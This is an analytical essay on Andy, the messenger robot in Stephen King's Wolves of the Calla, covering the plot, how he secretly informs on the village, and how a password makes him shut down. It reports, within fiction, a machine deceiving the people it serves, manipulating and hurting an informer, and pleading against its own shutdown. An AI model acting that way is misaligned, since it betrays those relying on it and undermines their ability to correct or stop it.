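# Andy the Messenger Robot in Stephen King's Wolves of the Calla

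## What is Wolves of the Calla about, and who is Andy?

Stephen King's *Wolves of the Calla* (2003) is the fifth novel in the Dark Tower series, a fantasy that borrows from Westerns, horror and science fiction. Its hero, Roland Deschain, is the last of the gunslingers, an order of armed peacekeepers something like Arthurian knights with revolvers. He is crossing a worn-out land called Mid-World in search of the Dark Tower, where all universes meet, because the Tower is failing and everything else will collapse with it. By the fifth book he has three companions from our own world, Eddie, Susannah and the boy Jake, and has trained them as gunslingers too. They come near Calla Bryn Sturgis (the Calla), a village of farmers and ranchers, a month before raiders are due to carry off its children. Andy, the village's messenger robot, sings and tells horoscopes while secretly informing for the raiders'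 masters.

King began the series in 1970 and had published four volumes by 1997. Readers then waited six years for the fifth. To thank them for their patience, he posted a free prologue of more than 11,000 words on his website, according to Writers Write's *Stephen King Offers Free Online Prologue to Dark Towers 5* (2001). Sources give the book's release date as either October or November 2003. King's website gives November on its page for *The Dark Tower: Wolves of the Calla*, and the publishers had announced November 4 in a press release that February, *Last Three Volumes in Stephen King's Dark Tower Series to Be Published* (2003). The October date probably belongs to Donald M. Grant, the small New Hampshire press that had published the earlier volumes and shared this one with Scribner. Telltale Books' bibliographic page, *Wolves of the Calla*, lists a first publication by Grant in October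 and a joint Grant and Scribner hardcover in November. November is right for the edition most people bought. By November 17, the novel was second on Publishers Weekly's bestseller list, with 785,000 copies in print after four printings, according to the magazine's *King Kudos* (2003).

King based the plot on two films. In Akira Kurosawa's *Seven Samurai*, farmers hire swordsmen to defend them against bandits who steal their crops. *The Magnificent Seven*, John Sturges's 1960 remake, turns the swordsmen into gunmen and the farmers into Mexican villagers. King told an interviewer in 2006 that he wanted to retell the story and raise the stakes: "instead of crops, the bandits steal children." SlashFilm's *Stephen King Used Seven Samurai And Its Western Remake* quotes the remark and points out that the novel opens with a line of Steve McQueen's from the Western. King also compares children to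 crops in the dialogue, where the richest farmer in the Calla argues against a fight by telling his neighbors that "children are like any other crop."

### The raids

The raiders, whom the villagers call Wolves, wear green cloaks and snarling wolf masks and ride gray horses out of Thunderclap, a dark land to the east, about once a generation. Nobody in the Calla has paper to keep records on, so the villagers disagree about how long ago the last raid was. In the town meeting that fills much of the prologue, part of which BookBrowse reprints, one man says it was twenty-four years ago, but Reuben Caverra says twenty-three. The Wolves took his sister Ruth while the two were playing under a pine tree, and he has cut a mark in the tree every year since. Tian Jaffords, the young farmer at the center of the prologue, estimates that there have been six raids in 120 or 140 years, in a village more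 than a thousand years old.

Nearly all children in the Calla are twins. The Wolves take one child from each pair, sometimes as young as three but never past puberty, and later send most of them back "roont", the local word for ruined. According to *Low Speech*, a glossary on King's official site, few roont children can speak and some never learn to use a toilet. They suffer agony as they grow to enormous size, and again when they die young.

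King shows what this means for a family by having Tian lead his wife, Zalia, to a window. Outside by the barn are Tian's twin sister, Tia, who is six and a half feet tall, and Zalia's twin brother, Zalman, who is nearly seven feet. Tian and Zalia are indoors instead of their twins only by luck. Tian's grandfather also lost his twin, who was snatched while the boys were playing jacks. The old man still thanks God that his brother was sitting closer to the road. Tian and Zalia have two pairs of twins and a two-year-old, Aaron, who was born single. The other mothers envy Zalia for Aaron because the Wolves leave singletons alone.

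The Wolves are robots whose masters serve the Crimson King, the great enemy of the series. The villagers don't know this. According to Bev Vincent's newspaper review, *Wolves of the Calla by Stephen King*, no one knows what the Wolves are or what they do with the children. The men at the meeting believe that the Wolves serve vampires and beast-headed creatures in Thunderclap. The Crimson King keeps human psychics, called Breakers, in a prison there and makes them wear away the Beams, the invisible lines of force that hold up the Dark Tower. The Wolves steal twins so that something taken from the children's minds can be fed to the Breakers to strengthen their powers. The children are then sent home with their minds emptied. The raids on the village therefore help the Crimson King's effort to end the universe. Robin Furth's *Stephen King's The Dark Tower* (2005), a concordance to the last three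 volumes, accordingly counts the defeat of the Wolves as both a rescue and a blow to the Breakers' efficiency.

### The quarrel over fighting back

Tian calls the men of the village together, and about 140 come. He wants them to fight, but he lets others make their proposals first, hoping each will prove unworkable. The worst comes from the Manni, a religious sect in blue cloaks. One of them suggests holding a month of festivities for the children, after which the parents would kill them all painlessly and leave the Wolves nothing but corpses. An elder adds that the raiders might never return to a village without children. Another farmer asks whether he would kill a whole town's children for a chance of that. Someone else proposes going west. The storekeeper replies that the Wolves would burn every farm while the villagers were away, and a third man says the Wolves would follow their trail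 and take the children anyway.

That leaves giving in, and the case for it isn't stupid. Wayne Overholser, the rich farmer with the remark about crops, asks what they would fight with: spears, rocks, a few bows and perhaps four rusty guns, against riders who carry fire-throwing weapons and flying blades. The Wolves have burned and killed before when people resisted. Louis Haycox, who has four-year-old twins, says that he loves them both and would give up one to keep the other, and his farm. Ben Slightman, a ranch foreman, allows that it is a hard decision, then observes that some empty-headed children may be better than everyone dead. (He has reasons of his own, which come out much later.)

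Tian's answers are partly personal. Overholser's two children are grown, and they were born two years apart, so he has never lost anything to the raids. When Tian asks which of the men have twins still young enough to lose, twenty-two raise their hands. To the plea that the Wolves always return the children, he shouts, in BookBrowse's text, "They return husks!" His larger argument compares the village to a tree, which can survive losing its leaves and even some heartwood but dies from the inside if people keep cutting the heartwood out. A community that hands over its children every generation, he says, will end up roont itself. George Telford, a smooth-spoken rancher, rebuts this quite easily. He asks whether Tian will tell his children, while the Wolves are shooting their mother, that it was for the sake of a make-believe tree.

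Tian is losing when the village priest, Pere Callahan, steps in. Callahan, whom the villagers call the Old Fella, is a character from King's earlier vampire novel *'Salem's Lot*. He tells the men to hire killers of their own and says three gunslingers and an apprentice are less than six days' ride away. The gunslingers' code obliges them to help if the village asks.

### Andy as the village sees him

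The men at this meeting argue about almost everything, even a one-year difference in the date of the last raid, but none of them disputes that the Wolves will arrive in thirty days. Tian got the figure from Andy, who has never been wrong on this one subject.

Andy is seven feet tall and very thin, and to Tian he looks like a small child's drawing of a grown-up. He has silvery arms and legs, three-fingered metal hands, a gold cylinder for a body and a stainless-steel barrel for a head, with blue electric eyes and a fixed smile. His voice is loud and nearly toneless. Many readers will picture C-3PO from *Star Wars*. His chest bears a maker's stamp in the style of a theater poster, in which North Central Positronics, in association with LaMerk Industries, "presents" Andy. His design, "MESSENGER (Many Other Functions)", and serial number, DNF-44821-V63, appear below. The five middle digits add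 up to nineteen, a number the gunslingers keep encountering in the last three books, though this may be a coincidence.

The stamp is a good example of how the prologue works on a second reading. At first the bracketed text seems like a joke, an old sales pitch on an obsolete machine, and the functions it mentions seem to be the ones Andy displays in the prologue. He carries gossip all over the Calla and sings songs, one of which has twenty or thirty verses. He loves giving horoscopes, which the villagers agree mean little. When giant wasps chased Tian's uncle out of a field, Andy, who can't be hurt by stings, found the nest so the family could burn it. He also warns the villagers a month before the Wolves come, though no one knows how he does it.

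King states that last fact openly and doesn't comment on it. The villagers have had generations to ask where Andy gets his information, but they have come to treat it as a property of the robot, as they might with a barometer. Tian briefly wonders why Andy survived when every other robot in the district vanished long ago, then decides that he doesn't care. Everyone believes that Andy is the last robot for miles around, which is badly wrong, because the Wolves turn out to be robots too. The first description of Andy even includes, as a comic tic, his habit of looking everywhere as he walks and clicking to himself while he stores, or perhaps erases, what he has seen.

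The gunslingers are less easygoing about Andy than the villagers, who have known him all their lives. Simon & Schuster's reading guide includes a question about why all four are so wary of him at their first meeting.

### The scene in the field

The novel opens with Tian plowing a stony, hole-ridden field his family calls Son of a Bitch. A mule would break a leg there, and mules are valuable, so he has harnessed his sister Tia instead. Andy comes up behind him and greets him so loudly that Tian screams. Tia lurches forward, the reins whip around Tian's neck, and he chokes and claws at them until another lurch throws him onto a rock. Andy, who has just declared himself at Tian's service, watches with his "usual large and meaningless smile" and does nothing. The scene is slapstick, and the reader is too busy watching Tian to blame Andy.

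Tian guesses the news before he hears it. When he says Andy's name, the robot gives him a horoscope in which a friend will call and business will prosper. Tian brushes this aside and asks why Andy has come, then whether the Wolves are coming, praying that the foolish thing will say no and start singing. Still smiling, Andy says yes, in one moon. Tian curses him and asks what use he is, and Andy says he is sorry the news is bad. Andy's insides click, his eyes flash a brighter blue, and he steps back and offers another horoscope, saying this is a fine time "for finishing old business and meeting new people". Tian throws a clod of earth at him, and a pebble in it clangs off the metal. Tia bursts into tears. Andy steps back again and suggests a hymn, "In Time of Loss, Make God Your Boss", but goes quiet when told to.

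Nearly everything in this scene reaches the reader through Tian, who calls Andy "silly", "stupid" and "idiotic". Tian is too furious with the robot for being tactless and irritating to suspect him of anything. The clod he throws also deflects the reader's suspicion, because it is plainly unfair to pelt a messenger for his message, and Andy's mild apology puts him, if anything, slightly in the right. The first-time reader who wrote the chapter-by-chapter read-along at Reactor, then called Tor.com, was misled in this way. She found Andy "of little help" and was curious about the Wolves instead.

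One exchange in the scene suggests that Andy may do more than recite. He tries once more, promising Tian "bright coins and a beautiful dark lady", and when Tian answers that he is married, Andy remarks that many a married man has had a mistress. To Tian he sounds "almost smug". King presents this as Tian's impression, just as he has already written that Andy's fixed smile only seemed to grow troubled, so a first-time reader can easily conclude that Tian is imagining things. The horoscopes also prove more accurate than their reputation suggests. New people arrive within the month and finish some very old business, and one of them, Susannah, is a Black woman who happens to fit the fortune-teller's phrase about a dark lady.

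As Tian walks home, Andy follows him with the news that strangers are traveling toward the village from the northwest. Tian, fed up, tells him to go away. King then stays with Andy for a few lines. The robot's relays click, his eyes flash, and he has "decided" to go and see the Old Fella, who is never rude to him, always willing to hear his horoscope, and always interested in strangers. This is the only moment in the scene when King narrates Andy's thoughts, and they could belong to any lonely old bore looking for company. The errand matters, though, because the strangers are the gunslingers. When Callahan tells the meeting about them, he turns to Slightman, of all people, and says, "I have it from Andy, who's seen them." None of the men in the hall asks how Andy could have seen anyone six days' ride away, although the whole village believes that he never leaves the Calla.

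## How does Andy betray the village, and how is he stopped?

Andy first speaks privately with a gunslinger when Eddie goes into the bushes to relieve himself after a meal with the party from the Calla. The robot comes up behind him silently and warns him about the poison ivy. When Eddie asks how he moves so quietly, Andy says, "Programming." He then offers a horoscope, as usual, but this one is alarmingly specific. He says Eddie will go "todash", or slip into another world, that night and find himself in New York. He adds that when the gunslingers hear chimes, they must all concentrate on one another or they will get lost.

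Andy knows so much that he ought to know about the Wolves, so Eddie asks him a string of questions about them. Andy clicks for more than a minute. Then he stops sounding like what Reactor's account of the scene calls an "idiot uncle", starts sounding like a robot, and asks for a password. Eddie doesn't have one. After ten seconds something thuds inside Andy, and the cold voice offers Eddie another try, which he declines. When Eddie asks why the information is restricted, Andy cites "Directive Nineteen".

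This suggests to Eddie that Andy knows something about the Wolves, since otherwise he would have nothing to withhold. Andy is also far older than the raids, so someone must have given him the order long after he was made. Eddie thinks Andy sounded smug, and reminds himself to stop treating him like a carnival fortune-telling machine.

The villagers have also run into Directive Nineteen, but over farm work. When Eddie visits the Jaffords farm and learns that Tian plows with his sister, he asks why they don't use Andy. They have tried, but Andy asks for a password and then refuses, citing the same rule. A farmer who knows Directive Nineteen as Andy's excuse for not plowing has little reason to find it sinister. Yet the idea of a spy isn't new to Tian's family. As Reactor recounts, Tian's grandfather once looked under a dead Wolf's mask and told only his son Luke, who warned that "the Red King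 always finds his henchmen" and made him promise silence in case word got back to the Wolves.

Jake is the first to see anything definite. He is camping on a bluff above the river with Benny Slightman, the foreman's son, while Andy supposedly watches over them. In the night Jake's pet, Oy, a small raccoon-like animal that can speak a little, leads him to a slope above the water. Jake sees Andy and Benny's father talking on the stones below. He would like to think Slightman has come to check on the boys, but after the talk Slightman goes neither to the tent nor back to the ranch. He heads due east, where there is only desert and then Thunderclap.

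Jake almost reports this to Roland the next day. In Reactor's *A Read of The Dark Tower* (2013), Suzanne Johnson writes that he decides against it at the last minute and talks about Susannah instead. Benny is the only real friend Jake has ever had. Jake keeps brooding, though, especially about Slightman's spectacles, because nobody else in the village owns a pair.

Roland doesn't know about the riverside meeting when Callahan proposes Andy as a guardian for the children. Roland has asked for six villagers he can rely on when the Wolves come. Callahan can name only five, and suggests Andy as the sixth because he thinks the robot would protect the children to the death. "From the Wolves?" Roland asks, and rejects the idea on instinct. But according to *A Read of The Dark Tower*, he still plans the town meeting around Andy's word that the Wolves are ten days away. This is reasonable enough,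 since the village would have stopped trusting Andy if he had given a wrong date.

### The night at the Dogan

On a trip to New York, Eddie finds a book by a Benjamin Slightman Jr. and suddenly has a bad feeling about the Slightman family. He and Roland return to the Calla convinced that Jake is staying among traitors. Jake is already investigating on his own. He has told Oy to wake him at moonrise, and he rides across the shallow river with a pistol in his bedroll and one of Slightman's neckerchiefs for Oy to sniff.

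The trail of boot prints and some much deeper prints ends at a military-looking building with fluorescent light in the windows. A sign identifies it as Outpost 16 of North Central Positronics, and another on the door reads "Welcome to the Dogan". King's glossary, *Low Speech*, defines a Dogan as a cross between a military control center and a high-security experimental laboratory. A voice gives Jake ten seconds to supply an entry code. He tries nineteen, which is wrong, then ninety-nine, which opens the door.

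The place is in poor shape. A skeleton in the remains of a khaki uniform lies in one corner, and of the thirty television monitors, four are dark and five barely work. But eight of them show the Calla. Jake can see Took's general store, the high street, the church and the living room of Callahan's rectory, where the other gunslingers are sleeping. The church and the rectory are only a few years old, so someone must have hidden the cameras in them since they were built. Jake is glad that he and his friends have done most of their talking on the porch and the lawn.

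The monitors also show the approach to the building, and on one Jake sees Andy and Slightman coming over the hill. He has just enough time to shut himself and Oy in an empty closet. There are microphones and speakers throughout the outpost, so he hears everything, as Reactor describes.

Slightman is nervous because something has stirred up the carnivorous cacti outside, and he thinks someone has been there recently. He is right, but Andy tells him he has a guilty conscience. Slightman tells Andy to shut up, then screams. "I only pressed a small nerve in your elbow, you know," Andy says, adding that he could do far worse. He explains that any future Slightman hopes to have in the Calla after the raid depends on the gunslingers' deaths and on Andy's silence, and tells him, "If you want it, I demand respect."

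Andy adds that he will take abuse from the other villagers but not from Slightman. He had seemed not to mind Tian's insults or the clod of earth Tian threw at him, but this remark suggests he was only tolerating them. He also apologizes in a new style, "from the bottom of my admittedly hypothetical heart".

Then keys clack, something whistles, and a voice from a place called Algul Siento asks for a password on behalf of Finli o'Tego. "Saturday," Slightman says. Jake has never heard anyone in this world use the word. Slightman reports that he has seen Roland and Eddie carry a heavy pink sack up to a cave in the hills, where there is now a door. He says the sack may have held some of Callahan's valuable books, in which case a Wolf might be sent to destroy them as an example. "Callahan will very soon be beyond examples," the voice answers. Slightman says the sack may instead have held maps of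 the way into Thunderclap.

Both guesses are wrong. The sack held Black Thirteen, a malevolent glass ball that opens the door to other worlds. Slightman also guesses wrong about where Roland will hide the children. Roland has been telling people that he will use an old mine, the Gloria. Slightman thinks this is a bluff and predicts a different mine, the Redbird, with the Sisters of Oriza on guard. The Sisters are village women who throw sharpened plates, and Susannah has joined them. Slightman considers Roland dangerous but "grown old in his thinking".

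While Slightman talks to Finli, Andy stands behind him and flashes his eyes in mockery, which Jake picks up by telepathy. Andy then sends his own report electronically. Jake, who comes from 1977, doesn't recognize the sound of a modem, so King steps in to explain it. The gunslingers will therefore know what Slightman has told Finli, but not what Andy has reported. In the closet, Jake does realize that a messenger robot would naturally carry messages.

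Before they leave, Slightman asks whether something in the control room looks different. It is the second time that night he has nearly discovered Jake. He decides he is only jumpy.

### What Slightman gets

At the Dogan, Slightman insists that he is doing this to save his son, Benny, not for his spectacles or the music box in his saddlebag. Benny was born a twin, but his twin is dead. Andy uses this to manipulate Slightman. After hurting and threatening him, Andy sends him home, assuring him that he is doing the right thing and that it isn't his fault he is "father to the only mateless twin" in the village.

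Roland and Slightman talk on the morning of the raid while riding together in a small wagon. Slightman has guessed that the gunslingers know about his betrayal, because Jake has started treating Benny differently. He expects to die for it and asks only that Benny not have to watch. Roland asks whether Slightman would have killed Jake if he had found him in the Dogan, and Slightman admits he would have.

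Slightman keeps coming back to his son, until Roland reaches over and jiggles the spectacles on his face. Roland calls them his brand and says the boy is a story Slightman tells himself so he can sleep. Roland has told himself a similar story. In the first novel he let Jake fall to his death (Jake has since returned) and told himself it was for the sake of the Tower. Reactor quotes him as saying, "The difference between us, the only difference, is that I never took spectacles."

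Roland's moral reasoning is a little hasty. A man who would betray his neighbors to save his child might also take a pair of glasses, so the glasses don't prove that the child was a pretext. Roland could have made a stronger case by counting the children. Benny and forty-nine pairs of twins ride out in the wagons that morning. The Wolves usually take one twin from each pair, so Slightman has agreed to give up forty-nine of his neighbors' children to keep his own. He had defended much the same trade at the first town meeting.

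Roland doesn't kill Slightman. Jake had begged for Slightman's life, for Benny's sake, and Roland had promised to spare him if he could. But Roland tells Slightman that if he gets the chance to die a hero that day, he should "do your son a favor and take it".

### Lying to the informers

By then Roland had known about both informers for more than a week and had put them to use. After Jake's discovery, the gunslingers and Callahan hold their council at the village Pavilion because Roland no longer trusts even the rectory's back yard. The Dogan's screens showed the Pavilion too, so either King forgot this or the cameras there have no sound. Roland assumes that Andy and Slightman are working alone. In Reactor's account of the council, he warns his friends not to believe anything he says at the coming town meeting, because "most of it will be lies." His father's rule was to smile first, then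 lie, and only then shoot. Roland also wants a lock for the outside of Callahan's privy, and won't tell anyone why.

They have to start smiling at once because Andy comes around the corner leading a column of singing children, conducting them with a crossbow bolt wrapped in banners. He reminds Eddie of the Pied Piper. Callahan, looking sick, says that generations of children have loved Andy. Roland replies, "That is about to change," then tells everyone to wave back. Eddie waves and calls Andy a "robot psycho" under his breath. The gunslingers are now hiding their hostility behind friendliness, as Andy does, and he shows no sign of noticing.

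Roland's largest lie is about the children. He lets the whole village believe they will hide up at the old mines, but he means to put them in the rice fields by the river. He also lies about how to kill a Wolf, telling even his own fighters to aim for gills in the chest when the vulnerable part is a spinning device on the head, hidden under the hood. If an informer passes these lies along, the Wolves will look for the children in the wrong place and won't think to guard their heads. Tian learns the truth minutes before the battle and is annoyed at having had to listen to so much "buggering bullshit".

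Roland wants Andy out of the way before the raid. Misleading him is not enough, since he is strong, fast and free to go wherever he likes.

Eddie takes Tian with him to set the trap, reasoning that even a smart robot won't expect trouble from a man who has brought a simple farmer along. They find Andy singing what sounds like opera. Andy gives Eddie a horoscope that predicts victory over the Wolves, and Eddie concludes from his flashing eyes that the robot is making fun of him. Eddie asks whether Andy will help them on the night before the raid. Andy clicks and says his programming won't allow it. Asked his age, Andy says he is more than two thousand years old. When Eddie asks how a robot that old came to have programming about the Wolves, Andy asks for the password.

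Eddie then tells Andy that Callahan has dozens of big guns from the gunslingers' own world, and that somebody needs to help load them onto a wagon on the eve of the raid. Andy clicks for a while, then says he can help that night after all. The story is good bait because Slightman's reports don't mention a store of guns, and a spy would have to investigate one. Andy's reversal also suggests that his programming forbids less than he claims. Tian asks afterward whether Andy believed the story. Eddie isn't sure, but he is certain that it surprised Andy.

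### The privy

Andy arrives at the rectory at six o'clock sharp, cheerful and asking for the guns. Eddie is waiting with Tian and Callahan's housekeeper, Rosalita, and has one of Roland's revolvers. Eddie tells Andy the guns are in the privy and are too heavy for him to move. Andy goes to the door and looks in. "Cry your pardon, Eddie of New York, but I see no guns," he says, as quoted in Reactor.

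Eddie nearly ruins the attack by stopping to call Andy a traitor. Andy whirls around faster than Eddie had thought possible, but Eddie fires in time and shoots out both of the robot's eyes. Jake had identified the bulging glass eyes as a weak point while looking for a hiding place in the Dogan. One online character database wrongly credits Jake with the whole scene.

Andy announces that he is blind and under attack and begins repeating "Code 7". Eddie shoves him into the privy, slams the door and slides the new bolt shut. The noise rises to a siren, and Andy starts to break through the wooden door, which will not hold him for long.

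Eddie shouts Andy's name and the word "password". Andy freezes, stopped by the routine he has always used to block awkward questions, and asks for the password in his machine voice. Eddie tries nineteen and then ninety-nine, the code that worked at the Dogan, but both are incorrect. Then he remembers that a verse someone had scrawled on a fence around a vacant lot in New York ended with 1999. Eddie tries that number, and Andy recites his serial number and asks how he may help.

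Eddie orders Andy to shut himself down. Andy doesn't refuse, but he pleads that his main power cells are 98 percent depleted and that he will never be able to start up again if he shuts down. Johnson's summary calls this information convenient, and it may be one last manipulation, but it may also be true. Andy's voice has become small and frightened, with what King calls "a horrible, self-pitying sadness," when he says, "Please don't make me. You bad man. Oh, you bad man."

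Andy obeys anyway. He reports in a third voice, deafening and impersonal, that his subnuclear cells and memory circuits are shutting down and that the process is 13 percent complete. The shutdown takes hours. Rosalita proposes burying him under the privy, and Eddie likes the idea very much. When Eddie goes to find Roland that night, the villagers are eating together, cheerful now that they have decided to fight. Andy is still audible across the town, announcing that the shutdown is 79 percent complete.

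Wayne Overholser, the rich farmer who had argued for giving in, comes to Roland the same evening and volunteers to help mind the children. He asks whether there is a traitor besides Andy, but Roland avoids the question.

### The battle and the three-wheeler

In the morning, Roland sends Jake, Benny and a pair of twins up the path toward the mines to scatter ribbons, combs and toys. The other children go into the rice. One of the twins breaks an ankle on the way back, and Jake and Benny drag him into the ditch with the fighters moments before about sixty Wolves come around the bend. The Wolves stop, click and whistle to one another, and follow the toys.

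The gunslingers and the Sisters rise from the ground on both sides of the ambush and aim for the Wolves' heads. The fight takes about five minutes, as Roland had said it would, and the defenders destroy every Wolf. They lose two of their own. A Wolf beheads Margaret Eisenhart, the wife of Slightman's employer, with a weapon like a lightsaber. Benny jumps out of the ditch and runs to her, and a flying grenade kills him.

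Slightman reaches the place first. He accuses Roland of murdering Benny in revenge and draws his crossbow, which Eddie takes from him. Roland seizes him by the neck to stop him from saying the rest, because he wants to protect Benny's name, if not his father's. Jake explains, as well as he can, that no bullet could have done this. Slightman asks whether his son was brave, and Eddie says he was. Then Slightman throws his spectacles on the ground and crushes them under his heel, saying he has seen enough.

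While the villagers celebrate, the gunslingers discover that Susannah has gone. Mia, a being who shares her body and is carrying a demon's child, has taken control and fled toward the cave with the door. Susannah has no lower legs, and her wheelchair lies wrecked below the steep part of the path. But someone had left Mia a three-wheeled motor vehicle, which the gunslingers find farther up with its engine still running. Reactor quotes the plate on its handlebar, which credits the brakes to North Central Positronics. Mia has already gone through the door and taken Black Thirteen with her.

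Jake says that Andy must have supplied the vehicle, probably from the Dogan. Privately he also suspects Finli o'Tego or Walter, the sorcerer who is Roland's oldest enemy, but Eddie is frantic about his wife and Jake doesn't want to make things worse. If it was Andy, he must have delivered the vehicle before six o'clock the previous evening, when he went to see about the guns.

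## Whom does Andy serve, and how does he differ from other fictional machines?

Before Eddie reached the Calla, a mechanical bear and a talking train had both tried to kill him. On the evening he destroys Andy, he wonders whether every thinking machine that still works in this world has turned against its masters, and if so, why. Suzanne Johnson, in *A Read of The Dark Tower*, doubts that Andy has turned against his. He has turned on the people of the Calla, she writes, "but were any of them actually his 'master'?" She assumes his master is whoever programmed him, and as far as she can see he has done nothing against that person.

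Most of what Andy does supports her view. He keeps the secrets Directive Nineteen requires him to keep, reports to the Dogan, and gives way to anyone with the right password. The best evidence is that he shuts down when Eddie orders him to, even though Eddie is an enemy who has just shot out his eyes and Andy has begged him not to give the order. A machine that had thrown off its masters would presumably have removed such a command if it could.

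The evidence for malice is more mixed. Tian and Eddie, who describe Andy as smug, both dislike him. His demand for respect from Slightman sounds like wounded pride, but it could also be ordinary spycraft, since a frightened informer is easier to control. His mockery is stronger evidence. He flashes his eyes in derision behind Slightman, who can't see him, and he doesn't know that Jake is in the closet. He has nobody to frighten or impress, and it is hard to imagine an order that would require the gesture, so he seems to despise Slightman on his own account.

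Andy can enjoy following orders without being a rebel, as many human collaborators have. Johnson is probably right about whom he serves, and Eddie is right to sense a personality in him as well as a program. Johnson hardly treats Andy as an innocent tool. After the Dogan scene she writes of his "cold metallic heart", and she finds his end very satisfying.

### Who gave the order?

More than one person programmed Andy. He is over two thousand years old, but in *A Read of The Dark Tower* the party from the Calla tells Roland that the Wolves began raiding only about 120 years ago. As Eddie works out, the order to keep quiet about them must have come later. If so, Andy did in a sense turn on his first masters at North Central Positronics, because someone else reprogrammed him.

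Eddie's reasoning is a little hasty, though. He takes Directive Nineteen to be a rule about the Wolves, but Andy also cites it when Tian's family asks him to plow, which can hardly matter to anyone in Thunderclap. The directive may be a general lock that the company put on Andy when it made him, and that someone later extended to cover the Wolves. Or Andy may dislike plowing and use the directive as an excuse. His knowledge of when the Wolves are coming, however, can't date from his manufacture two thousand years ago.

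In the last novel, *The Dark Tower* (2004), King introduces the people who receive Andy's messages. The messages go to Algul Siento, the prison that holds the Breakers. Its head of security, Finli o'Tego, is a taheen, one of the animal-headed people of Thunderclap, and has the head of a weasel. Finli's superior, Pimli Prentiss, is a former Attica prison guard who answered a newspaper advertisement. *A Read of The Dark Tower* puts Pimli's age at about seventy-five, so he can't have recruited Andy before the first raid unless the uneven passage of time in these books explains it. Pimli's superior is a man named Sayre, whom he no longer expects to hear from. Above Sayre is the Crimson King, who is rumored to be insane.

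Finli doesn't think much of machines. When the Wolves fail to come back from the Calla, he suggests a computer virus, because "computers on legs is all they really are". He also dismisses stories about a gunslinger coming out of the west as nonsense. This is odd, because Slightman and Andy had both told Algul Siento about Roland before the raid. Perhaps the reports never reached Finli, or he didn't believe them. King may also have lost track of them. Johnson calls Finli "unbelievably obtuse" for refusing to consider gunslingers.

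King never says who recruited Andy, whether that person reprogrammed him or only gave him orders, or whether Andy could have refused. The scene at the privy suggests that the recruiter did what Eddie did. Anyone who knew the number 1999 could have told Andy whom to work for.

### The bear, the train, the butler and the handyman

Eddie's idea that the machines have all rebelled comes from the third novel, *The Waste Lands* (1991). Its first machine is Shardik, a gigantic bear, part animal and part robot, that North Central Positronics built to guard one end of a Beam. By the time the gunslingers meet him, he has gone mad with age. They kill him by shooting off the revolving device on his head, which they call a thinking cap. The Wolves wear the same device, so Roland knows where to aim. *A Read of The Dark Tower* recounts his explanation of this to his fighters. Andy shuts down in a voice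 that Eddie last heard in Shardik's clearing.

The train is Blaine, an intelligent monorail that has also gone insane. Once the gunslingers are aboard, Blaine kills everyone in the city of Lud with poison gas, then tells his passengers that he plans to crash at the end of the line. They save themselves by beating him in a riddle contest. Blaine really has turned on the people he was built to serve, and he is open about it. At the Dogan, Jake hears Blaine in the recorded voice at the door and then in Andy, who sounds more like Blaine the longer he talks. Johnson notices that Andy also becomes pitiful when he loses, as Blaine did, and asks whether all the malfunctioning machinery in these books will "turn into whiny children".

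The fan wiki TV Tropes lists Andy and Blaine among the worst robots in the series. It lists only two, Nigel and Stuttering Bill from the last novel, as staying friendly and helpful.

Nigel is a domestic robot at the underground complex in Fedic, where the Crimson King's servants made the children of the Calla roont. Donald Newlove, in *When Kings Met at the Dark Tower*, a 2004 review of the novel for Kirkus, describes him as "a comic Jeevesian butler-robot" taken from Isaac Asimov and from C-3PO. Nigel meets the gunslingers after Andy, when Eddie already distrusts robots in general. Susannah has blinded Nigel, as Eddie blinded Andy, and the damage from her attack is gradually destroying him. Roland lets him stay but has him switch off his voice until someone says, "Nigel, I need you." According to *A Read of The Dark Tower*, Nigel wants to be sure that Roland won't destroy him over the experiments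 on the children, in which he says he had no part.

Nigel tells Susannah that he forgives her. Remembering how vengeful Andy was, she doesn't believe him and asks to see his hands, which have blood on them. Nigel explains that he has been killing rats in the kitchen, then jerks his head and starts spouting numbers. When the party walks through the kitchen, Susannah sees no sign of rats, alive or dead, and concludes that Nigel is lying and that someone is making him do it. She is right. He has been looking after Mordred, a monstrous baby who can turn into a spider. Mordred is the son of both Roland and the Crimson King, and he means to kill Roland. That night Nigel brings Mordred a live animal to eat, of the same species as Jake's pet, Oy.

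King calls Nigel an "Asimov Robot", a type prone to logic faults, and smarter ones have more of them. In *A Read of The Dark Tower*, Johnson takes this to mean that Nigel was built to tell the truth and that lying sets off his fits. She may be wrong, because Nigel is breaking down anyway and was already twitching and muttering numbers in French and German when he brought the food. If she is right, Nigel is very different from Andy, who has deceived the Calla for generations without stammering.

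Judged only by his actions, Nigel is a traitor too, since he waits on the gunslingers while hiding and feeding their enemy in the same building. But he is hard to hate, partly because King tells us that Nigel can no more resist Mordred's orders than a lead weight can resist gravity. King gives Andy no such excuse in *Wolves of the Calla*. We also never see Nigel laughing at anyone behind their back.

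Stuttering Bill has served an enemy as well. He works for Joe Collins, a jolly old comedian who lives near the Tower, and in *A Read of The Dark Tower* he shovels the paths, plows the roads and keeps the furnace going. Collins is really Dandelo, a creature that feeds on emotion and nearly kills Roland by making him laugh. According to the wiki's page on *The Dark Tower*, Dandelo couldn't make Bill hand over his command codes, so he gained control of him by ordering him to hand over the manuals that contained them.

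After Dandelo dies, Bill drives the survivors toward the Tower in his snowplow, with old rock music playing. He fits a motor to a cart for them and promises to sound an alarm if he sees Mordred. In *A Read of The Dark Tower*, he hugs Susannah goodbye and gets so emotional that his stutter returns. He also wonders whether he will have an afterlife, because there are people he would like to see again.

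So the wiki's division between bad and friendly robots is based on temperament. Judged by whose orders he followed, Andy has more in common with Nigel and Bill than with Blaine. All three worked for the gunslingers' enemies because those enemies could command them, while Shardik and Blaine were no longer under anyone's control. To answer Eddie's question, some of the machines have turned on their masters, but Andy probably hasn't.

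### The friendly betrayer

Andy could be called a friendly betrayer, a machine whose helpful manner hides that it works against the people it serves. Blaine doesn't fit this description because he isn't friendly. Nigel nearly does, but he is too bad at lying.

Machines like Andy are easy to confuse with robots that rebel. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) surveys some three hundred works and pairs each hope it finds with a corresponding fear. In one pair, people hope to use intelligent machines to dominate others and fear that the machines will rise up against them. In these terms, Eddie is worried about an uprising, but Andy belongs to someone else and is being used to dominate the villagers, exactly as his owner hoped.

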